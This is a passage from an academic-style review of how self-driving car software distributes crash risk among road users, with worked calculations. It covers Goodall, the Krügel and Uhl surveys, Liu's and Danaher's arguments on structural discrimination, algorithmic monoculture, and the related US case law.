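Goodall still prefers risk management to a fixed ranking of things to avoid. Gerdes and Sarah Thornton had proposed a car that avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Goodall points out that such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even if braking would make the crash slower and much milder. Risk management also lets investigators trace the car's calculation after a crash and adjust it, though this is harder if a neural network chooses the path.

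His main criticism of ordinary risk management is that it treats all lives as equal but ignores who bears a risk and who benefits from it. Another Google patent describes a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The self-driving car moves towards the small car, presumably because a crash with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without having been asked whether they accept the risk. The patent also allows the self-driving car to keep further away from vulnerable road users, so the company would still have to decide which consideration matters more.

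Goodall concludes that decisions about risk should account for a road user's vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. Vulnerability is the easiest to put into a formula because it affects how severe a collision would be, but it also depends on personal traits such as age and sex. Goodall cites research in which a 70-year-old was three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old, and a woman 28% more likely than a man. If similar differences hold for people outside cars, a car that minimised expected harm would give an old woman more room than a young man. Visitors to the Moral Machine mostly spared the young, but they were choosing between certain deaths, so old people's lower chance of surviving a crash was irrelevant.

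A car can't measure voluntariness or consent. Goodall says little about how to apply them, but he reproduces seven questions by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes the people who bear a risk from those who benefit and those who decide. The questions include whether the people at risk benefit, whether they know about the risk, and whether the decision-maker gains from putting others in danger. In the lane example, the passenger accepts some risk in return for a ride. The cyclist gets no ride, though he may benefit if the software has replaced a worse driver. The company makes the decision and earns the fare but bears none of the physical risk.

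These answers are a reason to give the cyclist more weight than his injuries alone would justify, and a reason not to let the company decide by itself, but an engineer can't use them to decide whether to leave him 1.7 or 1.9 metres. Individual consent is impossible in practice, because a company can't ask every cyclist, and if any cyclist could refuse, nobody could drive. At most, people can consent through rules they help make.

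Goodall also warns against using the value of a statistical life when somebody is almost certain to die. Paying $9.4 million doesn't make it legal to kill a person, and rescuers don't use that figure to decide whether to dig for trapped miners. He suggests that the weight given to a life should rise faster than the probability of death, perhaps exponentially. This would discourage a car from concentrating a high risk on one person in an emergency. It would hardly affect the lane example, because an exponential curve is almost straight at such small probabilities.

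### Stuck behind a cyclist

Experts consider more than risk in everyday driving. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, twelve from universities and six from industry, about what a self-driving car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They also showed the experts a video of a car taking its passenger to an important meeting, 20 minutes away at its current speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist who is going half as fast. The opposite lane is empty for the moment, but solid double yellow lines mean the car may not cross into it, and there is no legal place to pass in sight.

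The experts' reasons for or against particular manoeuvres fell into thirteen categories. The experts consistently put safety first, were flexible about traffic law, and also considered efficiency, comfort and what the public would accept. Suryana and colleagues use these answers to derive a framework that lets a car depart from a traffic rule if obeying it would undermine something more important.

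Putting safety first doesn't settle what the car should do, because the two ways of overtaking endanger different people. Crossing the lines gives the cyclist more room but puts the passenger and any oncoming driver at risk. Squeezing past within the lane reduces the risk to them but leaves the cyclist less room. Waiting avoids both risks, and each minute behind the cyclist delays the passenger by only half a minute. Yet if safety always came first, however small the risk, the car might have to follow the cyclist all the way to the office. A cost function needs a number for how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, and the experts' ranking doesn't provide one. The interviews are better evidence of which reasons matter than of how many experts would accept each one, since the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals.

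### Where the public would put the car

Krügel and his colleague Matthias Uhl asked the public more directly about probabilities. They began with three studies of 1,011 people in the United States, each of whom judged a single case. In the standard trolley case, 92% would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% still would. Support fell gradually as the researchers raised that chance to 20%, 50% and 80%, and 49% would divert the trolley when the chance was 80%.

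The third study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car that had to endanger either five road workers or one. The risk to the lone worker was always 1%, while the risk to the five ranged from 1% down to 0.2%. The answers were almost the same as in the trolley cases, starting at 90% when both risks were 1%. Krügel takes this as evidence that adding risk does not abruptly change people's moral judgments, contrary to what Nyholm and Smids suspected.

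The even split at the end makes sense if people care about expected deaths, because five people with a 20% chance of dying amount to one expected death, the same as one person who is certain to die. But support for diverting the trolley had already fallen when the five had a 50% chance of dying, even though diverting it would still have replaced 2.5 expected deaths with one. Some participants must therefore have considered something other than expected deaths. These cases also offer only two options, whereas a car can choose any position across its lane.

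The next study, in December 2021, had 1,807 adult participants in Germany, representative of the population by age, sex and federal state. Each saw one picture of a yellow self-driving car between two other road users and could slide the car sideways in 99 steps from a random starting position. Red bars showed the probability of hitting each neighbour, and the combined probability was lowest when the car was in the middle. Participants were told to assume that a collision would kill everyone involved. The 29 versions of the picture varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars, whether there was a cyclist on the right, and whether the participant was riding in the yellow car.

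On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, and moved it further when the difference was larger. They accepted a higher overall chance of a crash in return for a lower chance of the worst one. They did much the same when they imagined themselves as the passenger, accepting more risk to themselves. In a follow-up study, 92% of the 108 people knew that the middle was safest for the passenger, so this wasn't a misunderstanding.

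Krügel finds the result surprising because earlier surveys found that people wanted a car that protects its passengers. But Bonnefon's participants became reluctant mainly when asked what they would buy, which the German study didn't ask. The German study also described the risk as very small, and its participants gave up nothing by choosing a generous slider setting. The researchers suggest repeating the study with participants who lose real money if their car crashes, which would be a better test.

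Participants gave the cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. They can't have been allowing for the cyclist's fragility, because any collision would have killed everyone. They may have thought, as Berkey does, that cyclists deserve more protection because they endanger others less. Because the study excluded fragility, the most obvious reason for giving cyclists space, we can't use its results to decide how large *S* should be.

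Krügel argues that the public should have a say in how cars distribute risk because it takes part in traffic. A representative survey comes closer to meeting Goodall's condition of consent than a company deciding alone. But this survey included only people aged 18 to 69. It left out children and people over 69, who are among the easiest to injure.

### Agreement across countries

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the lane task to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar answers across countries. People generally considered both the probability and the severity of a crash rather than just minimizing its probability, and they did not treat cyclists significantly differently from other road users.

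The agreement across eight countries in the lane task may come from asking a less divisive question than the Moral Machine did, rather than from asking about risk. In the Moral Machine, responses differed between countries on how strongly to favour the young, women and people of high status. The German version of the lane task varied only the number of people and the kind of vehicle. Eight countries also leave less room for variation than the Moral Machine's 130. Giving participants a slider with a child on one side and an old man on the other would help to separate the two explanations.

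The finding is still useful to a company that wants one driving policy for several countries. It suggests that few people anywhere would object in principle to a policy that allows a few more minor collisions to prevent a serious one, but it doesn't show that they would agree on how many.

### Bull bars

Moving a car a few centimetres within its lane hardly changes anyone's risk on a single trip. Over enough miles, however, such small choices affect who dies, even though the software never has to select a victim. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) call this the statistical trolley dilemma in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*.

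In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan explain that many regulators banned bull bars, metal frames on the front of vehicles, because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles. A driver who fits a bull bar is not facing a dilemma and may only be thinking about protecting the car, but the choice still shifts some of the danger onto other people. Bonnefon and colleagues use the bans as a precedent and ask whether regulators should take the same approach to software that has the same effect.

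The comparison with a bull bar is a good one, except that a bull bar is much easier to notice than a driving habit, and an engineer can test what it does to a dummy. A habit of driving 20 cm closer to cyclists might show up only in the records of thousands of cars, where differences in roads, weather and traffic could hide it.

A regulator reading accident records would need to know the total deaths and the distance driven before objecting to a car's ratio of passenger to pedestrian deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues imagine one car whose accidents kill one passenger for every two pedestrians, and another whose accidents kill one passenger for every seven. If each model caused 24 deaths over the same distance, the first would kill 8 passengers and 16 pedestrians, and the second would kill 3 passengers and 21 pedestrians, which is five fewer passengers and five more pedestrians. But if the second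 model caused only 16 deaths over that distance, 2 of them passengers and 14 pedestrians, it would be safer than the first for both groups, even though pedestrians would make up a larger share of the people it killed.

Bonnefon and colleagues say that such statistics raise the same questions as the simplified dilemmas. One is certainly how to weigh a passenger's life against a pedestrian's. But a trolley case happens once, while a cyclist who rides the same road to work every morning encounters the same software repeatedly.

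## How can individually defensible choices add up to inequality between groups?

When one program drives a whole fleet, a choice that looks reasonable once may endanger the same kind of person every time the situation recurs. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, describes a self-driving car that is about to crash and can swerve into either of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. The choice makes little difference to the car's passenger, but the rider without a helmet would probably die if hit. A car that minimises harm would therefore hit the rider with the helmet.

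Lin thinks hitting the rider with a helmet penalises people for being responsible, and it creates the same perverse incentive as Leben's rule. By the same reasoning, cars would hit Volvos rather than flimsier vehicles, so people who paid for a safe car would become the preferred targets. Some readers may want the car to hit the rider without a helmet because he was reckless. Lin replies that they are then considering what people deserve, not only harm.

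### From one swerve to a pattern

In *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Liu, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, examines what happens when thousands of cars follow the same rule. He first outlined his answer in *Structural Discrimination and Autonomous Vehicles* (2016).

Liu argues that when we judge trolley cases, we ask what one agent should do on one occasion. The right answer is disputed, so a driver could defend hitting either motorcyclist. But a company installs the same software in every car, along with any preference it contains. The cars then respond the same way whenever the situation recurs, and results that would once have been scattered form a pattern. If the feature that determines who gets hit is more common in one group, that group is worse off. Liu calls this structural discrimination, meaning a lasting disadvantage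 to a group that results from how a system is arranged, whether or not anyone intends it.

Liu expects manufacturers to settle on a few platforms, as they did with personal computers. But he also thinks that companies training separate systems for similar goals, on similar roads, could end up with similar behaviour without sharing code or communicating. Five brands of driverless taxi in one city might then differ less than they appear to.

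Himmelreich made a related point about ordinary driving. The way one person approaches a crosswalk hardly affects the number of injuries in a country, as long as that person drives reasonably, but a programmer's decision sets a policy for every car with that software at every crosswalk. The programmer also has to be more exact than a driver, who can slow down by feel.

The weakest step in Liu's argument is the claim that the single choice is defensible. He thinks one driver could give acceptable reasons for hitting the grandmother instead of the girl in Lin's example, although a system that always did so would discriminate. Lin thinks choosing by age is wrong even once. If Lin is right, repetition multiplies a wrong already present in the single choice. The helmet case suits Liu's argument better, because hardly anyone would call a single attempt to minimise harm discriminatory.

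### Occupants, patterns and streets

Liu describes three types of structural discrimination, one of which is favouring occupants over everyone else. A car's passenger and its manufacturer have a stake in the outcome, unlike the stranger at Thomson's switch. Liu worries that they will ask which pedestrian the car could hit with the least harm to the passenger, rather than whose death would be the lesser evil. Lin had already noticed that a car designed only to protect its occupants should hit the lightest person available, often a child. Liu recommends consulting pedestrians as well, and compares this to asking the workers on the track what the trolley should do.

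Patterns of harm, such as the injuries to riders with helmets, can arise without any ill will. Liu also imagines a deliberate version, in which people carry an "immunity device" that makes cars hit someone else.

The remaining type concerns changes to streets. Liu expects cities to rebuild roads around self-driving cars and perhaps to ban pedestrians from some of them. He points to the American laws against jaywalking, which the growing car industry promoted in the 1920s. He also repeats the political theorist Langdon Winner's account, in which the planner Robert Moses had some 200 bridges over Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, limiting poor and Black people's access to a public park at Jones Beach. Bridges last for generations, so their effects are harder to undo than those of driving software, which a company can update.

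The argument about repetition applies to favouring occupants as well as to the helmet case, because shared software would repeat either preference. It doesn't apply to closing roads to pedestrians, which excludes them whatever software the cars run. Liu's evidence that such closures will follow is mostly historical analogy.

### What the argument leaves out

IEET, the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, published a more formal version of Liu's argument in 2017. Its author, the philosopher John Danaher, begins with indirect discrimination, in which a rule with an innocent purpose disadvantages a group. A hair salon that requires its staff to show customers their hair may exclude some Muslim applicants without meaning to. If only one salon has the rule, they can work elsewhere, but if most salons have it, the discrimination spreads across society. Danaher then argues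 roughly as follows:

1. If people make a rule without considering possible discrimination, and the rule applies in most cases, it will probably have an unintended discriminatory effect on a large scale.
2. The people who design rules for crash optimisation will probably not consider discrimination, and most self-driving cars will probably follow those rules.
3. Crash optimisation will therefore probably have an unintended discriminatory effect.

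Danaher defends both parts of the second premise. He argues that trolley cases encourage designers to look for the least bad outcome in one crash rather than across a society, and that manufacturers will want to standardise their software, partly because their cars are likely to learn from pooled data.

He considers the first premise fairly uncontroversial, but it also requires that whatever a car's rule responds to be more common in one group than another. Suppose a car always swerves left when it has to swerve. Its designers have ignored discrimination completely, yet no group is worse off unless its members are more often on the left.

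Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of female motorcyclists and 60% of male motorcyclists wear helmets. A car must hit either a randomly chosen man or a randomly chosen woman from these riders, and it hits whichever one is better protected. In 36% of such cases only the woman has a helmet, so the car hits her. In 6% only the man has one, so it hits him. In the other 58% they are equally protected, and the car chooses at random. Overall, it hits the woman 65% of the time, even though its software doesn't use sex as an input.

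The phrase "in most cases" matters more for salons than for cars. A job applicant needs only one employer to say yes, so a rule does the most damage when nearly every employer follows it. A pedestrian can't choose which cars she meets, so if a third of them follow a biased rule and the rest are neutral, she still bears a third of the extra risk she would face if they all followed it.

### The arithmetic of a slight preference

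Liu gives no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how the pattern grows. Suppose a fleet meets *N* dilemmas, each between one member of group A and one member of group B. The car strikes the person from A with probability *p*. On average it strikes *Np* people from A and *N*(1 − *p*) from B, so the expected gap is

$$Np-N(1-p)=N(2p-1)$$

The table gives the results for 1,000 dilemmas. The last column shows the standard deviation of the gap, which measures how far chance typically moves the gap from its expected value.

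| Probability of striking A | Expected victims from A | Expected victims from B | Expected gap | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 31 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Aggregation is the summing of many small effects that point in the same direction. It makes a bias larger and easier to see. In ten dilemmas with *p* at 0.6, group A would fare no worse than group B about 37% of the time, so an observer might easily conclude that the cars were fair. In 1,000 dilemmas that would almost never happen, because the expected gap grows in proportion to *N*, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of *N*.

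The Moral Machine's measure of preferences equals 2*p* − 1. It was 0.49 for age, so if cars chose as the Moral Machine's visitors did, the older party would lose 490 more dilemmas per 1,000 than the younger party.

Real cars will rarely have to choose a victim, but they pass people all the time. Suppose a fleet drives 10 billion miles and passes a vulnerable road user once every 10 miles. On each pass it moves a 1 in 100 million risk of death from group B to group A. The number of deaths it moves is

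$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}{10}\times\frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}=10$$

Group A can expect ten more deaths than under a neutral driving policy, and group B ten fewer, even though no single pass would worry anybody. For comparison, Liu cites a rate of about one death per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States, which would mean about 100 deaths over the same distance.

Shifting ten deaths onto A, compared with an even split, would take 20 dilemmas if the cars always struck A and 100 if they struck A 60% of the time. In the second case, cars would have to choose between two lives once every 100 million miles, which is as often as human drivers now have a fatal accident of any kind. This is a good reason to expect most of any inequality to come from ordinary driving.

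The result depends heavily on the assumed risk per pass. If that risk were ten times smaller, the ten deaths would become one. But the assumption is not unreasonably high compared with the earlier example of a car between a cyclist and another vehicle, where moving 20 cm from the middle towards the cyclist added eight collisions per ten million passes. If one in 80 of those collisions killed the cyclist, the move would add one death per 100 million passes.

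### Does it matter that every car runs the same software?

Liu thinks the crucial difference between software and human drivers is that software removes the variety of independent decisions. The following invented cases suggest that this uniformity doesn't by itself widen the gap between groups.

| Who decides in 1,000 dilemmas | Victims from A | Victims from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drivers: 500 would always strike A, 500 would always strike B | 500 | 500 | 0 |
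| 1,000 drivers: 600 would always strike A, 400 would always strike B | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| One program that strikes A 60% of the time | About 600 | About 400 | About 200 |
| One program that always strikes A | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The drivers who split 600 to 400 in favor of striking A produce the same expected gap as the program that strikes A 60% of the time. The expected gap depends only on the average probability of striking A, so replacing varied drivers with uniform software does not change the gap if that average stays the same.

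But the average could plausibly change, because a program that always responds to a situation in the same way can't reproduce a 60–40 split. If its designers find out what most drivers would do and program the car to do that every time, a 60% preference becomes a 100% one, and the gap grows from 200 to 1,000. A program could instead keep the split by choosing at random, a remedy that Danaher mentions in passing.

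A uniform rule can also produce a much larger gap than separate decisions would, even when the expected gap is the same. Suppose a company is equally likely to program its cars to always strike A or to always strike B. Before it decides, the expected gap over 1,000 collisions is zero, as it would be if 1,000 drivers each tossed a coin. But the drivers would typically end up with a gap of around 30, while the fleet is certain to end up with a gap of 1,000 in one direction or the other.

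Researchers have studied the same problem in hiring and lending, where they call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) explains that a shared algorithm may be more accurate case by case, but can fail for all its users at once in conditions that don't suit it. A fleet could likewise have an excellent record until it encountered an unfamiliar kind of mobility scooter, which every car misinterpreted in the same way.

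In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that sharing an algorithm generally makes it more likely that a whole group will lose out. They imagine employers who fill a fixed number of jobs entirely by algorithm. The same number of people end up without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. If we know nothing about the algorithms, any given group is also as likely to be shut out when employers share one as when they don't.

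The choice between one shared algorithm and several depends on what we know about them. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, using a single one is guaranteed to do the most damage to some group, while several might offset each other. If no algorithm is that biased, a single one can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan don't find any of these assumptions clearly more realistic than the others.

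The comparison with jobs works well for two-person dilemmas, because each has exactly one victim, but less well for ordinary driving, where better software can reduce deaths in both groups. A self-driving fleet might reduce total deaths so much that even the less favoured group is safer than it was with human drivers.

### Failing the same people

A shared average can also hide repeated failures, because an accurate system may still fail the same few people every time. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this in *Picking on the Same Person* by dividing the proportion of people whom every decision-maker fails by the proportion expected if the failures were unrelated. They designed the measure to separate repeated failure from average accuracy.

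To apply this to cars, suppose two companies each have software that fails to recognise 10% of pedestrians.

| Which cars fail to recognise a pedestrian | Unrelated failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies' cars | 1% | 10% |
| One company's cars | 18% | 0% |
| Neither company's cars | 81% | 90% |

Bommasani's measure would be 10 for the identical failures, since 10% is ten times 1%. In hiring, this would clearly be bad, because ten times as many applicants would get no offers. The effect in traffic is harder to judge. A pedestrian needs every car to detect her, so identical failures endanger fewer people than independent failures would, 10% instead of 19%. But all of those people are in danger from both companies' cars. The average risk is the same, but it is concentrated on fewer people. If most of them belong to one group, the group as a whole is disadvantaged too.

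Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components cause such repeated failures. In three datasets used in fairness research, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing one large pre-trained model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it. The study did not test self-driving cars, but its finding about training data supports Liu's suspicion that separate companies could produce similar patterns.

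Uniformity also has an advantage. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm rather than many. Liu concedes a similar point about hand-written rules. If a company discovers that its cars pass too close to cyclists, it can correct all of them with one update, which nobody can do with a million human drivers. But an update can also introduce a bias overnight, and someone has to be checking for it. The behaviour is also harder to correct if it comes from training.

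### Do human drivers cancel each other out?

Whether self-driving cars widen the gap therefore depends on how biased human drivers are now, on average. Danaher points out that Liu assumes drivers' choices vary a great deal. Danaher thinks this may be true, since people's moral judgments shift with context and mood, but doubts that we can verify it until self-driving cars dominate the roads.

Variety among drivers narrows the gap only if some strike A more than half the time and others less than half the time. If half of all drivers strike A 55% of the time and the other half 65% of the time, the gap in 1,000 dilemmas is still 200.

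In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. An object, animal or person stood in each of the two lanes ahead, and the driver had to choose which to hit. A simple model that gave each obstacle a single value described the choices well, and the results were consistent across participants. This is some evidence that drivers' preferences are largely shared.

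*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including many driving experiments. Drivers in these experiments generally saved the young rather than the old. In one experiment with 189 participants, they saved children over elderly people 91% of the time. At that rate, 820 more elderly people than children would die in 1,000 dilemmas. Preferences based on sex can be weaker. In a trolley experiment that Sütfeld and colleagues describe, participants who had to choose between a man and a woman hit the man about 58% of the time, which would mean 160 more male than female victims in 1,000 dilemmas.

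These drivers' preferences don't cancel out, at least for age, but real drivers may not have time to act on them. Sütfeld and colleagues found that severe time pressure made choices less consistent. In another study in the review, 32 drivers who had two seconds to react and poor visibility didn't even reliably spare the larger group. If panic makes a driver's swerve close to random, *p* moves towards 0.5 and the gap shrinks.

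Part of Liu's argument still holds, though for a different reason from the one he emphasises. In an emergency, human choices may balance out because people are too slow to act on their shared preferences. Software is fast enough to apply the preferences built into it, so a program that copied drivers' considered choices could create a pattern that the drivers themselves never produced.

Ordinary driving gives people more time to decide, but their habits can still favor the same group without coordination or shared software. *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015) found that at a crosswalk in Portland, Oregon, twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians as white ones before a driver stopped. Employers also seem to differ mainly in how biased they are. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial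 bias in interview decisions.

So Danaher's doubt is justified. Where human drivers' habits already favor one racial group, software that applies the same rules regardless of race could narrow the gap. Software trained to imitate human drivers might preserve it, as Himmelreich warned.

### Fair software and unequal exposure

Even software with no bias at all can leave one group with more deaths, because some people encounter cars more often than others. Exposure is how often a person or group encounters the cars that could harm them. A group's expected deaths are the product of three quantities:

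$$\text{deaths}=\text{people}\times\text{encounters per person}\times\text{risk per encounter}$$

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 residents. People in the poorer one each cross a road in front of a self-driving car 1,000 times a year. People in the richer one, who mostly travel by car, do so 250 times. Even if the software treats every pedestrian identically and every crossing carries a 1 in 100 million risk of death, the poorer neighbourhood can expect one death a year and the richer one a death every four years.

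A bias multiplies this difference. If the cars also expose people in the poorer neighbourhood to twice the risk per crossing, that neighbourhood can expect two deaths a year, eight times as many as the richer one. Removing the bias would bring the ratio back down to four. To reduce it further, the company would have to make every crossing safer or drive more cautiously where people walk a lot, or the city would have to change the streets.

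Exposure also matters for individuals. If each pass adds a 1 in 100 million risk, as assumed earlier, and 20 self-driving cars pass a cyclist on each of 250 working days a year, the cyclist's added risk is 1 in 20,000 a year. Someone who rides the same road one day a week has a fifth of that risk. The total number of deaths across the fleet would not show this difference.

### When one disadvantage leads to another

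Adding up a thousand equal risks is aggregation, whereas compounding occurs when an existing disadvantage makes the next one larger or more likely. Writers on this subject often use "compound", "cumulative" and "aggregate" interchangeably.

For example, a pedestrian who is badly injured may lose her job, sell her car and have to walk more, which exposes her to more traffic. Similarly, if a neighbourhood road feels dangerous, residents who can afford to drive may stop walking along it. The city then removes a crossing because few people use it, and those who still have to walk face faster traffic with fewer places to cross.

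The difference shows up over time. Suppose a driving policy adds a 1 in 100,000 risk of death each year for people who walk in that neighbourhood. If nothing else changes, the added risk totals about 5 in 100,000 over five years. If each year's added risk makes the next year's 20% higher, the total is about 7.4 in 100,000, and the fifth year's added risk is more than double the first's.

Liu's account of patterned outcomes involves only aggregation, since one car's swerve doesn't make the next one more likely. Inequality could compound through the effects on streets that he describes. He expects the three types of discrimination to do the most damage when they interact, and thinks people at greater risk might start to avoid certain roads. This is possible, but he doesn't show that it has happened. Harm can also lead to lower risk, for instance when a city builds a crossing after several deaths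 on one road, though residents with money and political influence will probably get their crossing sooner.

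## When is an unequal pattern of risk unjust?

Not every difference in death rates is unjust. People who ride motorcycles for fun die on the road more often than people who take the train, and few would say that anyone has wronged the riders. It would be harder to accept a gap that arose because cars passed too close to pedestrians in a poor neighbourhood. The two gaps could be the same size, so we can't judge which is unjust by size alone.

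Discussions of when unequal risk is unjust usually start with discrimination. In his IEET article, Danaher says that direct discrimination occurs when someone intentionally disadvantages people because they belong to a particular group. A car company would discriminate directly if it programmed its cars to give less room to people who looked homeless. Indirect discrimination doesn't require that intention. For example, if cars were programmed to hit the better-protected of two motorcyclists, and women wore helmets more often than men, women would be hit more often. Danaher treats structural discrimination as a more general form of indirect discrimination, in which a whole system places undue burdens on a group.

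We can't use this definition to find out which gaps are wrong, because we have to decide that a burden is "undue" before we can call the pattern structural discrimination.

### What discrimination law covers

Liu argues that courts may not recognise such a pattern as a wrong. Each of the car's decisions is small and defensible, the software is meant to reduce harm, and nobody intends to hurt a particular group. He quotes the legal theorist Scott Veitch, who says a loss is a legal wrong only if it involves a breach of the law. A family could still sue over one crash, but the affected group might have no claim about the pattern.

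His main evidence comes from American constitutional law. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.*, a village's refusal to rezone land had a racially disproportionate impact. According to Illinois Issues' *Judicial Rulings* (1977), the Supreme Court held that such an impact doesn't by itself violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The challengers had to prove racially discriminatory intent or purpose.

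Liu thinks this requirement could defeat most claims about artificial intelligence, because software doesn't intend anything. That doesn't follow, because a court could examine the intentions of the people who chose the software. But those people will usually have meant only to prevent crashes, so such claims would often fail anyway. The guarantee also restricts governments rather than private companies.

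Liu cites a later traffic case, *City of Memphis et al. v. Greene et al* (1981), as confirmation. It concerned a street that ran through a white residential area. The city closed the street's north end, which led towards a mainly Black area, to reduce traffic and make the streets safer for children. The U.S. Supreme Court found no discriminatory motive and accepted the city's reasons.

This case supports Liu less directly than he suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court applied an 1866 civil rights law and the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, rather than the equal protection clause. It also described the harm as an inconvenience to motorists, and a court might take an increased risk of death more seriously.

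Other laws cover some of the harm that the Constitution doesn't. In *Arlington Heights*, the Supreme Court sent the case back so that a lower court could consider whether the village had violated the Fair Housing Act. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, explains that American statutes in areas such as employment and housing forbid some policies with a "disparate impact", the American term for indirect discrimination. An employer can defend a policy by showing that the business needs it. She adds that other countries have stronger and broader prohibitions, though they also allow a policy with an adequate justification.

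Liu's claim is therefore too general, but he has identified a real gap, because laws about employment and housing don't cover the risk a passing car poses to a pedestrian. Even under a broader law, the company behind the car could argue that its software prevents deaths overall. That is a strong justification unless another design would prevent nearly as many deaths and share the risk better.

Liu also discusses Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires the law to protect everyone from discrimination "on any ground such as" race, sex, property or other status. Structural discrimination seems to him to fall outside the article, although it conflicts with the protection the article guarantees. He also doubts that pedestrians could complain about software that favours passengers, because access to a self-driving car is not an innate characteristic.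 But property, which the article lists, isn't innate either, and the article doesn't mention intent, so its wording supports the pedestrians' complaint more than he allows.

A company that tries to correct an unequal pattern of risk may be accused of discriminating by doing so. The University of Oxford's *What is Indirect Discrimination?* describes how the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' test to avoid indirect discrimination. White firefighters who had done well sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the city had discriminated against them because of race. A car company would take a similar legal risk if it adjusted its software by race, but it could give every pedestrian more room without classifying anyone.

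### The immunity device

Discrimination can also be deliberate and have a respectable motive. After the chemist Antoine Lavoisier was guillotined, the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange remarked that a hundred years might not produce another head like his. Liu asks whether society might likewise want its cars to spare exceptional people. His immunity device would use a transmitter to identify its bearer to self-driving cars. A car about to hit the bearer would steer away, even if that endangered someone else.

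Liu thinks this might seem reasonable if only a few people, such as geniuses, had the device, since governments already give political leaders extra protection. But other people would want it too. Manufacturers could offer it to loyal customers, and insurers could sell it. The device would be useless if everyone had one, so sellers would have to rank everyone, and cars would spare whoever ranked highest. Liu points out that it would then be simpler for the car to aim at the lowest-ranked person within reach.

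A small model shows why demand would spread. Suppose cars face a fixed number of dilemmas, each between two random pedestrians, and a share *q* of pedestrians carry the device. The car hits a bearer only when both people are bearers, which happens in *q*² of the dilemmas. Without the device, the same people would have made up a share *q* of the victims. Compared with a world without devices, the two groups' risks are therefore multiplied by

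$$\text{bearers: }\frac{q^2}{q}=q\qquad\text{everyone else: }\frac{1-q^2}{1-q}=1+q$$

When a tenth of pedestrians have the device, each owner's risk falls by 90% and everyone else's rises by 10%. When nine tenths have it, each owner's risk falls by only 10%, while the remaining pedestrians face nearly twice their original risk. The gap in risk between owners and non-owners stays the same, so people keep buying the device until everyone has paid for one and faces the same risk as at the start.

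Danaher contrasts the device with health insurance. A rich person who buys better cover doesn't necessarily harm a poorer one, and the higher premium may help to pay for the poorer person's care. But someone who buys immunity is paying for a car to hit another person instead. A public authority could assign ranks rather than sell them, perhaps raising the rank of people with small carbon footprints and lowering the rank of criminals. Danaher finds lowering ranks as a punishment more acceptable at first sight than a market, because punishment already involves harming someone intentionally. But he notes that anyone who opposes corporal or capital punishment may have reason to oppose this too. The punishment would also be very uneven, since most offenders would never notice it and a few would die for the same offence.

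Danaher is uneasy about the device but doesn't conclude that it should be illegal. He points out that even with a ban, someone would have to decide how cars allocate risk, unless the cars did so at random. That is true, but the decision doesn't have to rank people. For example, a car can give more room to anyone on foot without knowing who they are.

The device is hypothetical, but a cost function that gave executives a higher value than homeless people would rank pedestrians the same way without transmitters.

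### If every group is safer than before

The device makes some people less safe so that others can be safer. Self-driving cars might instead make everybody safer, but some groups more than others. It isn't obvious that anyone would have grounds to complain about that.

In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen gives three reasons to doubt that such a disadvantage is always unjust. His first is that a group may do worse in one respect while the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is fair. His second is that justice concerns individuals, whereas indirect discrimination concerns group averages, which hide differences within each group. His third is that indirect discrimination could be unjust in itself only if strict equality were the right standard. That standard faces the "levelling down" objection, which is that strict equality implies that making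 some people worse off is in one way good, even when nobody benefits.

The table applies several principles to two groups of a million people each. Car users mostly travel by car, and walkers mostly go on foot. The figures are invented and show deaths per year.

| Situation | Car users | Walkers | Total | Principles that object, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-driving cars | 130 | 150 | 280 | Not assessed |
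| After: occupants come first | 20 | 120 | 140 | Priority to the worst-off and maximin: walkers could be safer. Fair shares: walkers get little of the benefit. Compounding: if the cars build on a past injustice to walkers. Strict equality: the rates differ |
| After: risk is shared | 60 | 85 | 145 | Minimising harm: five more people die. Strict equality: the rates differ |
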